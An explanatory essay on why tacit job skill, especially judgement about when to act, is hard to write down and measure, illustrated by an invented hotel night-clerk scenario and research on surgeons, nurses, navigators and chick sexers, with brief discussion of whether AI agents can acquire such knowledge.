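# Why tacit job skill is hard to document and measure, and how to evaluate whether an agent has it

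## What does it mean to know when to act?

Knowing when to act means noticing that something may need a response, then deciding whether, when and how far to respond. Nurses, control-room engineers and receptionists all depend on this judgement, because most of the signals that reach them in a shift need no response. It rests largely on tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words, or has never put into words. That makes it hard to teach and test, whether the agent doing the job is a person or AI software that acts on its own.

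In this invented example, a clerk works alone at the front desk of a ninety-room hotel from eleven at night until seven in the morning. Messages arrive by text, email and telephone, and a few come from machines such as the boiler. The clerk can answer a message, wait, or wake the duty manager, who is asleep upstairs and has a full day's work ahead. A binder under the counter holds the hotel's procedures.

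On one night, four messages matter. At 1:10 the boiler sends a low-pressure alert, as it does most nights, and the pressure usually recovers within ten minutes. At 2:20 a guest in room 308 texts to ask whether a nearby pharmacy is open. She and her husband came back early from dinner, and he was leaning on her arm. At 3:00 a guest on the fourth floor complains about voices in the corridor, which belong to a wedding party whose taxi is due at 3:10. At 4:00 a tour company emails that its coach will arrive at 6:00 instead of 8:00, with forty people expecting breakfast. Only the manager can call in the cook early, and the cook needs an hour's notice.

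Suppose the clerk has learned the binder by heart and follows every procedure in it, but the night still goes terribly. The procedure for boiler alerts is to inform the duty manager, so the clerk wakes her at 1:10. The binder has a list of pharmacies, so the clerk sends the guest in 308 the nearest address. Noise complaints require a visit to the floor, so the clerk goes up and scolds people who are already putting on their coats. Changes to group bookings go into a note for the day shift, so the clerk leaves one, but that shift starts an hour after the coach arrives.

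### The parts of the skill

A better clerk first notices the cue. The guest in 308 has not asked for help, only for a pharmacy at twenty past two. The clerk then has to interpret that request in light of the situation. At six in the evening, from a guest with a cold, the same question is a request for directions, but from this couple, who came back early from dinner, it may be the start of an emergency. Only then can the clerk decide whether to respond with more than an address.

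Choosing when to act is separate from deciding whether to act. With the coach email, the clerk certainly has to wake the manager, so only the timing is in question. Waking her at 4:00 would take away most of an hour's sleep for little gain, and 5:30 would be too late for the cook, so a little before five is about right. With Room 308, the clerk must also decide how far to go. The clerk could text back, telephone, knock on the door, wake the manager or call an ambulance, and the larger steps are more disruptive and harder to undo.

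Finally, knowing when to act includes knowing when to leave things alone. The good clerk glances at the boiler reading, sees it recovering and does nothing, and gives the wedding party its ten minutes. These decisions use the same skill as the telephone call to 308, but an observer would have trouble telling them from inattention, because a clerk who had fallen asleep would also have left the boiler alone.

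A person can have one of these abilities without another. A clerk might be quick to sense trouble but very bad at judging how strongly to respond, and call an ambulance for a headache. Another might respond sensibly to every problem that somebody points out but never spot one unaided.

### Four outcomes and two questions about any score

Each message creates a decision point, where the agent could act, ask, wait or leave things alone. Comparing what the agent did with what the situation required gives four possible outcomes.

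| | The situation required action | The situation did not require action |
|---|---|---|
| **The clerk acts** | Hit: the clerk telephones room 308 and learns that the husband has chest pain. | False alarm: the clerk wakes the manager about a boiler that recovers by itself at 1:20. |
| **The clerk does not act** | Miss: the clerk leaves the coach email for the day shift, and forty people find no breakfast. | Correct restraint: the clerk lets the wedding party wait for its taxi. |

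The number of missed urgent messages and the number of false alarms mean little separately, because a clerk could avoid all misses by waking the manager for every message, or all false alarms by never waking her. How to weigh the two depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Anyone who scores such outcomes must also ask whether the scores are reliable and valid. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements, or different raters, agree. If two managers separately read the log of the same night and mark the same decisions as mistakes, their marking is reliable. Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score. Full marks on a quiz about the binder support the conclusion that the clerk knows the binder, but give very little support to the conclusion that the hotel can leave the clerk alone at night. The quiz may well be perfectly reliable, in that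 the clerk would get full marks again next week.

### Knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle described a chess player with the clerk's problem. A clever player teaches a stupid one every rule and tactical tip he can think of. The pupil memorises them and can repeat them on request, but still plays badly. Part of the trouble is that he is unlikely to think of "the appropriate maxim" when he needs it. Even if it comes to mind, he may not see that it fits the position, or how to use it.

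Ryle argued against the view that acting intelligently means first consulting a truth and then applying it. His main argument is a regress. People can consult a truth cleverly or stupidly, just as they can play chess well or badly. If acting intelligently always required first consulting a truth, then consulting that truth intelligently would require consulting another, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something does not reduce to knowing that certain things are true, however many of them one knows.

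Ryle's view still allows some of the skill to be written down. He accepted that one can in principle explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he thought rules drawn from good practice had a proper use in "manuals for novices". But he denied that having the explanation or the rules amounts to having the skill. On his account, the binder is useful to a clerk in the first week but describes poorly what a clerk with ten years' experience does. He also distinguished drill, which produces habits that run without thought, from training, which produces someone able to judge and correct their own performance. A hotel could drill a clerk to ring upstairs at every boiler alert, but the clerk would need training to decide which alert is the unusual one.

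Philosophers still argue about this. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson have defended the opposing position, that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* cautions that much of the recent debate has misappropriated Ryle. An employer probably doesn't need to settle the question, because on either view, having the chess player recite maxims won't reveal what the player lacks.

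### Knowing more than one can tell

Ryle explained why knowing the rules is not enough. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, considered why skilled people often cannot state the rules at all. *The Tacit Dimension* later put the point in its best-known form: "we can know more than we can tell".

Polanyi's explanation distinguishes two ways of being aware of something. A cyclist attends to the road and to staying upright, and relies on countless small muscular adjustments without attending to them. People recognise a face in the same way, relying on features they could not list. Polanyi's example was Klaus Fuchs, who hesitated to identify a suspected accomplice from photographs and recognised him only from a film of the man walking about. The details serve as clues to a whole, and a person who inspects them one by one tends to lose sight of it,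 as a batsman misses the ball if he looks at his bat.

Recognising that a situation is wrong seems to work similarly, and Polanyi took some of his examples from diagnosis. Textbooks list the symptoms of a disease, but a student cannot use the list until he has learned to apply it at the bedside under a teacher's guidance. An instruction works only if the learner makes an intelligent effort to see what it refers to. A clerk can follow the instruction "Call the room if a guest seems unwell" only if he can already tell when a guest seems unwell.

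Polanyi also cited experiments, including one in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but named the wrong ones when questioned. Polanyi conceded that such studies cover only a narrow part of the subject. A shock syllable is also very different from a text message about a pharmacy. But the studies show that a person can respond correctly to a cue while being mistaken about what the cue was. Polanyi also noted that people could readily observe the cues in themselves once somebody had identified them. So an agent could, with help, describe some of what it cannot describe today.

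### Three reasons why knowledge stays tacit

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that the term "tacit knowledge" covers three different things, which he admitted he had conflated in earlier work. Stephen Henry, in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, illustrates them with examples from medicine and points out that Polanyi described a process of knowing, whereas Collins sorts knowledge by whether anyone could make it explicit.

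Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins gives the example of balancing on a bicycle, and he thinks science could in principle spell such abilities out. Relational tacit knowledge is unstated "for no deep reason," as Collins puts it. Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to be told. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community's practice, and people acquire it by living or working with those who have it. Collins sees no foreseeable way to make it explicit, though he allows that a future theory of social life might provide one.

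Collins's standard example of unstated knowledge comes from physics. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) retells how scientists tried to build an early gas laser from circuit diagrams. Many naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed. Those who had spent time with a group that had a working laser copied that group's odd habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the top electrode. This kept one lead short, which turned out to be essential. For a while people could follow the habit without understanding the reason, which was later written down.

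For the clerk, the unstated kind includes the fact that the boiler recovers by itself. It also includes the husband in 308 leaning on his wife's arm, if the evening clerk saw this and did not think to mention it at handover. Someone could have told the clerk either fact in a sentence. The collective kind covers judgements such as how much noise is too much in this hotel at three in the morning, or how worried one should be before disturbing this particular manager. Collins found the same division in a master baker's work, where a machine can take over much of the work but not the judgement of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. Bodily knowledge hardly matters to someone reading messages. It matters more where the cue comes through the hands, as when a doctor taps a patient's chest and judges the sound and feel.

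So judgement about when to act draws mainly on the unstated and collective kinds of tacit knowledge. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because, as Collins stresses, they usually occur together and feel alike to someone learning them.

Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave researchers a paper, by a physics professor, that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them called it "professionally done", but they recognised it as fringe work and decided not to pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the citations ran in a closed circle, and the theme was an old one among opponents of relativity. One physicist volunteered that he knew about "the risk in missing an unknown Einstein", so he chose not to act knowing that he might miss something. Collins and Thorne treat the decision as an expression of collective tacit knowledge. The knowledge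 involved may not all be tacit, since the physicists could name most of these signs once Collins asked. The cut-off is harder to state. Collins and Thorne observe that one could build an index of self-citation and still not know how much self-citation should rule a paper out. The case also shows only that the physicists agreed to ignore the paper, which doesn't establish that they were right to ignore it.

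### From stated rules to learned examples

When computers entered the workplace, tacit knowledge began to affect which work could be automated. A conventional program follows a procedure that somebody has stated in full, so tasks whose rules nobody can state are hard to program. The economist David Autor named this difficulty Polanyi's paradox in a 2014 paper, *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, and used it to explain which jobs computers had replaced. Machines had taken over routine office and production work, much of it in the middle of the pay scale. People still did the work that required persuasion or problem-solving, as well as manual work that required adapting to changing surroundings. On this account, a hotel could automate the night clerk's billing decades before it could automate the decision about room 308.

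With machine learning, nobody has to state a rule for software to follow it. A program that learns from examples adjusts itself until its outputs fit a large collection of past cases. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that Google's subsidiary DeepMind had trained on large numbers of earlier games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Autor's paradox therefore no longer holds in its original form, because software may still be able to learn to act on a rule that nobody can write down.

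The difficulty is now that the examples may leave out information that bears on the decision. A Go board shows both players everything relevant to the next move, but the hotel's message log has only the text from room 308 and the clerk's reply, and omits the couple crossing the lobby at nine o'clock. Collins and Thorne make a similar point about large language models, the systems behind current chatbots. They argue that these models learn mostly from writing, while experts form much of their judgement in conversation within small closed groups. Collins (2024) likewise argues in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that learning from the internet is not the same as growing up in a society. Both papers allow that models able to handle speech might one day acquire something equivalent. Their argument is about access to information, so it is weaker where an AI agent can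 listen to the handover and read several years of the desk's correspondence.

Whether such an agent would have tacit knowledge is disputed. Collins would not apply the word "knowledge" to machines, because they do not share human social life. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. His definition depends on a system's internal causal structure, not its upbringing. Collins's own test for people is practical, in that someone who can ride a bicycle knows how to ride one, whether or not they can explain it. The hotel manager can judge the agent in the same way, as she would any night clerk, by whether it would have telephoned room 308, and she does not have to settle the dispute to do so.

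## Why can skilled workers not simply write it down?

Suppose the hotel's best night clerk is leaving, and the manager gives him a month to rewrite the binder for his successor. The new binder will probably be better than the old one but still fall short. The clerk has done some things so often that he no longer notices doing them. Some of his skill is recognizing when a rule applies, and another rule can only partly replace that. He also depends on colleagues, equipment and records, not just on what he knows. He could easily write down the rest, but nobody has asked him to, or he would rather not.

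### Practised steps drop out of the description

The clearest measurements come from surgery, where experts teach by describing a procedure aloud and researchers can compare the description with a list of steps. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) examines how surgeons teach cricothyrotomy, an operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. Researchers filmed three expert surgeons teaching it at the University of Southern California, then interviewed them using cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation methods that uncover the cues and decisions behind skilled work. They interviewed three more surgeons, drew up a master list of 46 steps, and checked the teachers' words against it.

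| Kind of step | Steps on the master list | Average number the teachers left out |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

While teaching, the surgeons often mentioned an action without explaining how to do it, and they explained the "how" for only 13% of the action steps. In the interviews, they recalled 44% of the whole list unaided. Their filmed teaching had covered about 40%, so being away from the students made little difference. Prompts from the interviewer raised their recall to 66%, which still left out a third of the steps.

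The study covers only six surgeons and one procedure. The list has about five decision steps, so mentioning one more raises a teacher's coverage by about twenty percentage points, which makes the 73% a rough figure. The list also came from interviews, so it may lack steps that all six surgeons overlook, and a teacher who operates slightly differently would seem to have forgotten something.

Teachers might also leave things out on purpose, to spare a beginner. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) tried to rule this out in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*. They filmed three surgeons, all with a reputation as outstanding teachers, performing a colonoscopy while junior doctors only watched, and told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The three described 43%, 25% and 38% of the decision points on a checklist the researchers made from later interviews. The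 checklist includes judgements about when to stop, such as whether the patient is tolerating the procedure and how hard one can push without causing harm.

A single analyst built the checklist from interviews with the same three surgeons, and the paper gives the number of decision points as fourteen in some places and sixteen in others, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But all three surgeons were good teachers and were told to leave nothing out, and each still left out more than half of the decisions.

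Sullivan and colleagues attribute this to practice. A beginner knows the steps as facts and can state them. After years of repetition, an expert performs them as a single routine with little conscious attention and can no longer readily recall the separate steps. The two surgical studies measured the omissions but not this process, so the explanation rests on other research into expertise.

Experts may find it especially hard to recall decisions that prevented trouble. For *Identifying the cognitive demands on experts' decision making in liver transplantation*, Morozova, Martindale and Currie (2017) interviewed four transplant surgeons in Edinburgh, who sometimes struggled to recall specific cases. The surgeons said that operations in which their expertise had averted complications did not register in their memory. The sample was small and from one hospital, but the remark also fits the night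 desk. A clerk remembers the night the ambulance came but forgets two hundred nights when he rightly left the boiler alone. Interview techniques such as the critical decision method, which takes an expert back through a remembered incident, may therefore miss many of the times he was right not to act.

### Somebody has to see that a rule applies

Suppose the clerk forgets nothing and writes, "Wake the manager if it is urgent." The rule is good, and he may follow it himself. But his successor, reading the rule at 2:20 with the text from room 308 on the screen, still has to decide whether a question about a pharmacy is urgent.

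The clerk could add a second rule, that a message is urgent if a guest may be seriously ill, but the successor would then have to decide whether this guest may be seriously ill. A third rule might tell her to suspect illness whenever somebody asks for medicine at night. But that rule might also cover a man who wants a plaster for a blister, and it would miss the woman in 308, who asked only whether a shop was open. A fourth rule could separate those two cases, but somebody would still have to match its words to a situation. Either the list of rules never ends, or at some point the clerk recognizes that a case fits without using another rule.

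This argument is old. Immanuel Kant defined judgement as the capacity "to distinguish whether something falls under a given rule" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*). In the *Critique of Judgement*, he observed that if judgement had to follow an objective rule, it would need another faculty of judgement to decide whether the rule fitted the case. Ryle's regress has the same structure, although he was concerned with what it takes to consult a truth intelligently.

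The regress stops when everyone applies a rule's words in the same way. Once "low" is defined, a cheap sensor could apply the rule "Wake the manager if the boiler pressure stays low for fifteen minutes". But so precise a rule suits only the cases its author foresaw. A clerk who followed it to the letter would wait the full fifteen minutes even if water from a burst pipe were coming through the ceiling. "Wake her if it is urgent" would cover the burst pipe, but it gives a novice very little help with room 308. Whoever writes the binder has to trade clear guidance for novices against coverage of unforeseen cases.

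Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied people using a large photocopier with a computerised help system, whose designers had assumed that people act by carrying out plans. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) argued that plans do not determine what people do. She called them "resources for people's practical deliberations about action", and said they have to be vague because nobody can foresee the circumstances in which people will use them.

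Suchman compared a plan to a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the landscape because the traveller will be able to see it. The map is useful only if the traveller can match it to the ground, and nobody can learn to do that from the map alone. The binder also depends on a clerk who can look up and see what is happening in the lobby.

She also pointed out that people can always describe an action afterwards as if it had followed a plan. If the clerk telephones room 308 and writes "guest possibly unwell" in the log, a reader will assume he applied a rule about unwell guests, but he may only have felt that the message was odd. A manager who compiles procedures from the log would then be collecting reasons the clerk supplied later.

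Even a patient author may be unable to write out all the background that a rule takes for granted. Suchman describes an exercise in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked his students to write down what the speakers in a simple conversation had said and, beside it, what the speakers had understood. The work grew as Garfinkel demanded more accuracy and clarity. When he told the students to assume that he would know only what they had literally written, they gave up and complained that the task was impossible. In Suchman's reading, every explanation added something else that needed explaining, so the students had no existing list to copy out.

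Garfinkel set an extreme standard for explanation. The new clerk speaks the language and has stayed in hotels, so the person writing the binder can stop explaining much sooner, but he has to guess where. Suchman's case is also mainly an argument, supported by close observation of people using one machine, and it doesn't measure how much of an ordinary job is hard to describe.

### Part of the knowledge is outside the worker

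Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation on US Navy ships, came to think that no single worker could write down everything the job requires. He had set out to study how individuals think at work. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he recounts that he realised only after his first study period at sea how far the thinking was spread across the navigation team.

In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins describe how a ship's navigation team finds the ship's position near port. Observers take bearings through telescopic sights and report each one as three digits. A plotter draws the bearings as lines on a chart. Two lines would be enough to fix the position, but the procedure requires three, which cross to form a small triangle. If one bearing is wrong, the triangle grows and the plotter can see that there is an error. The researchers recorded surprisingly high error rates, but the teams caught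 nearly all the errors themselves.

The teams could do this partly because of how sailors' careers progressed. Novices started by taking bearings and later moved on to processing them, so a person who received a doubtful figure had usually done the job that produced it and could guess what had gone wrong. Apparently nobody had planned this progression to help catch errors. An interviewer who asked a bearing observer how the ship avoids errors would learn about reading a scale. The plotter could explain the triangle but might not think to mention the order in which sailors learn the jobs.

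An engineering breakdown disabled an important piece of navigational equipment on a ship as it was entering harbour. After a chaotic search for a new way of working, the team settled into a stable one. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, argues that the new division of labour arose largely without reflection, as each person adapted to the task in front of them. In his view, the organisation found the solution before any of its members did. Even readers who doubt that an organisation can find anything can accept that, for a while, nobody aboard could have written the new procedure down, though they could have learned it once it was working.

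In *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, Tyre and von Hippel (1997) examined how people solved problems with new manufacturing equipment. They found that the clues and resources available depended on the setting. An engineer writing instructions in an office may therefore miss a clue that is obvious on the factory floor.

The night clerk relies on an evening receptionist who mentions when a guest looks ill, and on a log that shows how the boiler usually runs. If the hotel replaced the receptionist with a check-in machine, the clerk would start missing things even though he was no less skilled. Interviewing him at length would not fully capture how the job gets done, because some of what he depends on would have to come from the receptionist.

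### Some of it nobody has asked for

Other omissions have much more ordinary causes. The clerk may leave out how the boiler tends to behave because it no longer occurs to him that others might not know.

People who know something find it hard to estimate what others would think or do without that knowledge. Economists named this difficulty the curse of knowledge in 1989. In a 1990 experiment by Elizabeth Newton at Stanford University, people tapped out the rhythms of well-known songs and predicted how many of the songs listeners would name. The tappers, who knew which song they were tapping, guessed too high. Neither warning people about the bias nor paying them to avoid it seems to reduce it. But its strength varies. In a 2014 replication of a well-known experiment on what people assume others believe, the effect was less than half as large as in the original.

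The curse of knowledge also makes the other gaps in the binder harder to find. When the clerk rereads his draft, he fills in the missing steps from memory, so it looks complete to him. A newcomer would notice that something was missing, but perhaps only while using the binder at 2:20 in the morning.

Workers may also have good reasons not to write down what they know. A full account of the job might make the clerk easier to replace. It might also show that he has ignored most boiler alerts for years, although the rules in the old binder required him to report every one. If he writes that he waits ten minutes after an alert and the boiler then fails, the manager will have written evidence that he broke the rules.

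Hatcheries offer a small example of such an incentive. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed professionals who sort newly hatched chicks by sex, because egg producers do not want to spend money feeding males. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid its sexers a cent for each bird they sorted correctly and charged them thirty-five cents for each mistake. A sexer who was unsure about a bird could ask a colleague or call it male, which "buried" any mistake, presumably because nobody would rear the bird and find out. Anyone could write this rule down, but a sexer would be unlikely to volunteer it for the employer's manual. The researchers learned of it by asking, so the example is better evidence that sexers had a reason to withhold the rule than that they actually withheld it.

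### How much is only unrecorded?

The same trade, chick sexing, provides the best argument that much "tacit" skill is merely unrecorded, though it had looked like a perfect example of knowledge that nobody can state. In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey (2002) reports that expert sexers say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide, and simply see that a chick is male or female. They sort up to a thousand birds an hour with over 98% accuracy, and the skill reportedly took years to learn.

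Biederman and Shiffrar watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in fifty years. They gave him photographs of chicks' genitals and asked him to circle the part that mattered. When they compared the circled areas, they saw that a tiny bump bulges in males and is flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

They then tested whether the difference was enough to teach the skill. Thirty-six students and academics with no experience sorted eighteen photographs, half of them of males, that included many rare and difficult types. One group then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to look and which shapes to look for. Their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. The other group sorted the photographs again without the sheet, and their accuracy went from 59% to 54%. Five professionals averaged only 72% on the same photographs.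 The instructed novices also began to miss the same photographs as the professionals. The correlation between the instructed novices' and the professionals' scores across the photographs rose from 0.21 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match.

After a minute with the sheet, the novices still could not do the whole job of a chick sexer. The sheet covered only the visual part, and a sexer also has to open the bird's vent without injuring it. The professionals may have done poorly with photographs partly because they can press on the bump of a live chick and watch it change shape. The sexers estimated that they had needed two or three months to reach 95% accuracy, and years more to learn the rare types. The researchers also did not assign people to the two groups at random, since each group came from a different university.

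Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that when a worker says "I just see it", the skill may still be describable. None of the professionals remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked their work. Some already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so they could nearly state the useful knowledge, but nobody had written it down.

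The experiment also suggests that an outsider can recover some of what practice has made automatic, since Carlson could point to the right place and the psychologists could describe what was there. Surgery provides similar evidence. For *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) interviewed six surgeons and used the interviews to write a course on the cricothyrotomy. They randomly assigned twenty-six medical students and junior surgeons to that course or the usual one. Working on a model, those who took the new course averaged 17.75 out of 19 on a checklist, against 15.14 for the others. The checklist came from the same interviews as the new course, which gave those who took it an advantage. But trainees do appear able to learn steps that experts tend to omit, once somebody has written them down.

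The chick experiment is a much weaker answer to the regress. Its instructions worked because people largely agree on what counts as a bulge, but they agree much less on what counts as urgent. The experiment has no bearing on the navigation team's problem, because each photograph contained nearly everything a novice needed. A chick sexer also has to classify every chick, has only two answers to choose from, and can find out which is right by cutting the bird open. The clerk has to notice that a text about a pharmacy raises a question at all. He can wait, and if he does telephone, he may never learn whether he needed to.

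The hotel could use the experiment's design to find out which parts of the job are merely unrecorded. The manager would give new clerks the best written account she can get and see how closely their decisions match the old clerk's. After reading one line about the boiler, they might handle it just as he did. A page about guests like the couple in 308 would probably help less, and how much less would depend partly on how well somebody had questioned the old clerk before he left.

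## How much can careful interviews recover?

The clerk wrote his binder from a general idea of the job. An interviewer could instead ask him about one particular night. Researchers who study skilled work often do this with the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s while studying how fire commanders make decisions. Such methods are now common in medicine. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* (Swaby, Shu and colleagues, 2022) found 81 articles that used cognitive task analysis to study how clinicians decide.

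### Going back through one incident

In *Cognitive Task Analysis*, Brown, Power and Gore (2024) describe the interview as four passes over the same incident. The expert chooses a difficult case in which he made the decisions himself, and tells the story from start to finish without interruption. The interviewer then asks whether anything relevant happened before the story began or after it ended. If the clerk told the story of room 308, the question might bring out what the evening receptionist had told him about the couple at handover.

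On the next pass, the interviewer retells the story, the expert corrects it, and together they draw a timeline. They mark each moment when the expert's understanding of the situation changed or when he could have done something else. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, include alternatives that the expert never considered but a less experienced person might have chosen. Without the interviewer's help, the clerk would probably say only that he saw the text and rang the room. The timeline shows two separate steps before the call, in which he read a question about a pharmacy and then suspected that somebody was ill.

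The interviewer then goes through the marked moments and asks what the expert noticed, what he expected to happen next, what else he could have done and why he didn't do it. The answers can be concrete. One fire commander said he used the colour of the smoke to judge how hot the fire was.

In the last pass, the interviewer asks about things that did not happen, such as what a novice would have done, or what would have happened if the clerk had not telephoned. Klein and MacGregor found the second kind of question especially useful with wildland firefighters, because the answers showed what the firefighters had been expecting and therefore why they had acted.

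The expert only has to recall an event, and the interviewer looks for the rule afterwards. But the result depends on the expert's memory. Klein and MacGregor preferred incidents from the previous three months, though they thought people remembered vivid ones well for a year or more because they had thought about them and discussed them since. Discussion can also make a story neater than the event was. Militello's doctoral thesis, *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (2026), cites a study in which people reported their incidents in the same way three and five months after the first interview. This is good evidence that the accounts are consistent, but people can also repeat the same mistaken account.

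The interviewer also does not judge whether the expert chose well. Brown and colleagues treat this as a core assumption of such studies, which aim to find out how the expert reached the choice. The interview could therefore reveal why the clerk phoned room 308 without establishing that he should have.

### When to watch and when to call

*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) shows how well the method can capture nurses' judgement about when to act. The study examined how nurses in neonatal intensive care detect necrotizing enterocolitis, an infection in which part of a baby's bowel dies. The disease kills 20% to 40% of the babies who develop it, so early detection is critical. But the early signs are subtle, and all of them are likely to appear at some point during a baby's stay, whether or not the baby has the disease.

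Militello's team interviewed fourteen nurses with at least five years in neonatal intensive care and five with one to three years. Managers had nominated the more experienced nurses as experts in assessing patients. Each interview lasted up to two hours. The interviewers asked first for a case in which the nurse had suspected the disease and been right, then for one in which her hunch had been wrong, and for one in which she had missed the early signs or attributed them to something else.

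The researchers divided the stories at each point where the nurse's assessment changed, which gave 117 changes, or 3.8 per incident on average. For each change, they coded the cues, the nurse's concern on a four-level scale, whether she suspected the disease, and what she did. Then they counted which cues went with which level of concern.

An increase in the baby's girth appeared in 29% of the changes at the lowest level, 45% and 44% at the middle two, and 19% at the highest. So a nurse cannot judge how worried to be from a swelling belly alone, and the guide that Militello drew from the interviews uses combinations of signs.

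| What the nurse finds | What she does |
|---|---|
| One or two early bowel signs, such as a growing belly, fluid left in the stomach or traces of blood in the stool | Watches for more bowel signs and for signs of infection |
| Two or more early bowel signs together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, or more pauses in breathing | In most cases notifies a doctor or the nurse in charge, so that staff can stop feeds and assess the baby |
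| Any late bowel sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, no bowel sounds or visible blood in the stool | Calls the doctor at once |

Nursing textbooks of the time often listed the signs without separating early from late ones, and most concentrated on the abdomen. The guide adds the order in which to expect the signs and a response for each stage. Militello also found that experienced nurses interpreted a sign in the context of the particular baby. When a value was out of range, they searched the chart for another explanation before treating it as a warning.

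This is much better than "Call if the baby seems unwell", and a new nurse could use it on her first shift. But it gives no instruction for three early bowel signs without infection, or for one early sign with infection. One of the signs of infection is the "look of the baby", which a newcomer still has to learn to recognise at the cot.

The guide is also based on remembered cases, and the interviewers never asked about babies who showed a worrying sign but whom the nurse rightly left alone. This is probably the most common outcome on the unit, but the method tends to leave out such cases even when experts remember them, because Brown and colleagues require an incident in which the expert's actions directly affected the outcome.

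Without those cases, nobody can work out how often one or two early signs lead to the disease, or how many unnecessary calls the middle row of the guide would produce. Estimating either would require records of every baby who showed the signs, including the many who turned out to be fine. Militello set out to show that the interviews were feasible, and the study did not test whether nurses who used the guide made better decisions.

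### How firm are the findings?

Two people independently coded 24 of the 117 changes, and Militello measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the raters agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. Suppose each rater marks half of the passages as showing that the nurse called somebody. They would agree on half of the passages by chance. If they actually agree on three quarters, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.5.

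Agreement between coders (kappa) was 0.808 for the cues, 0.815 for the level of concern, 0.739 for whether the nurse suspected the disease, and only 0.495 for what she did. Militello doesn't explain the difference, but watching a baby more closely is hard to classify, because one reader may count it as an action and another as waiting. The low figure means that people reading the transcripts disagreed about what had happened, not that the nurses disagreed about what to do. One coder then coded the remaining changes alone, so the record of actions is the least dependable part of the data, although it matters most for deciding when to call.

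Militello was also surprised to find few differences between the two groups. She suggested that the less experienced nurses may already have learned these strategies, since all of them had been nursing for at least two years. That is plausible, but five people are too few to reveal anything except a very large difference. The interview may also recover the part of the skill that both groups can describe and miss the part that separates them.

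A related study from two years earlier, by Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993), gives the method some support. They used critical decision interviews to find out how neonatal nurses recognise sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Militello cites this work in her thesis as evidence of validity. The interviews brought out expertise that existing training materials did not cover, and an independent sample of nurses judged the findings accurate, useful and specific. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the interviewees were merely describing private habits. But these nurses could only compare the findings with their own understanding of the work, and they and the interviewees could share the same mistake.

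### Does the written result help anyone else?

One way to test an account of a skill is to teach it to people who lack the skill, and surgeons have done this most often. Edwards, Coombs and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, found twelve studies with 327 participants, including the cricothyrotomy course described earlier. When they pooled the randomised trials, surgical trainees taught using cognitive task analysis scored 1.36 standard deviations higher on procedural knowledge than those taught conventionally, and 2.06 higher on ratings of their technique. A standard deviation measures how widely scores typically spread, and by convention a difference of 0.8 counts as large.

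Each of these averages comes from only four trials, and the plausible range for technique is 1.17 to 2.96. A broader meta-analysis of twenty studies, which Brown and colleagues cite, gives a smaller but still large effect of 0.87. Most of the surgical trials tested people on simulators or models. Only one, on placing a tube in a large vein, reported outcomes for patients. Patients whose doctors had the new training had no complications and the other group had two, which is too few to show a difference.

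The two trials that enrolled only medical students found no benefit to students' technique. Edwards and colleagues suggest that learners need some surgical experience before they can use what the experts describe. If so, a better binder would help a clerk who has worked nights elsewhere more than it would help someone on a first job.

The surgical trials provide strong evidence that careful interviews recover teachable knowledge, but much less evidence that they recover knowledge of when to act. A trainee performing a procedure on a model has to make decisions along the way, but she doesn't have to notice which of twenty patients needs the operation, because someone has already decided to perform it.

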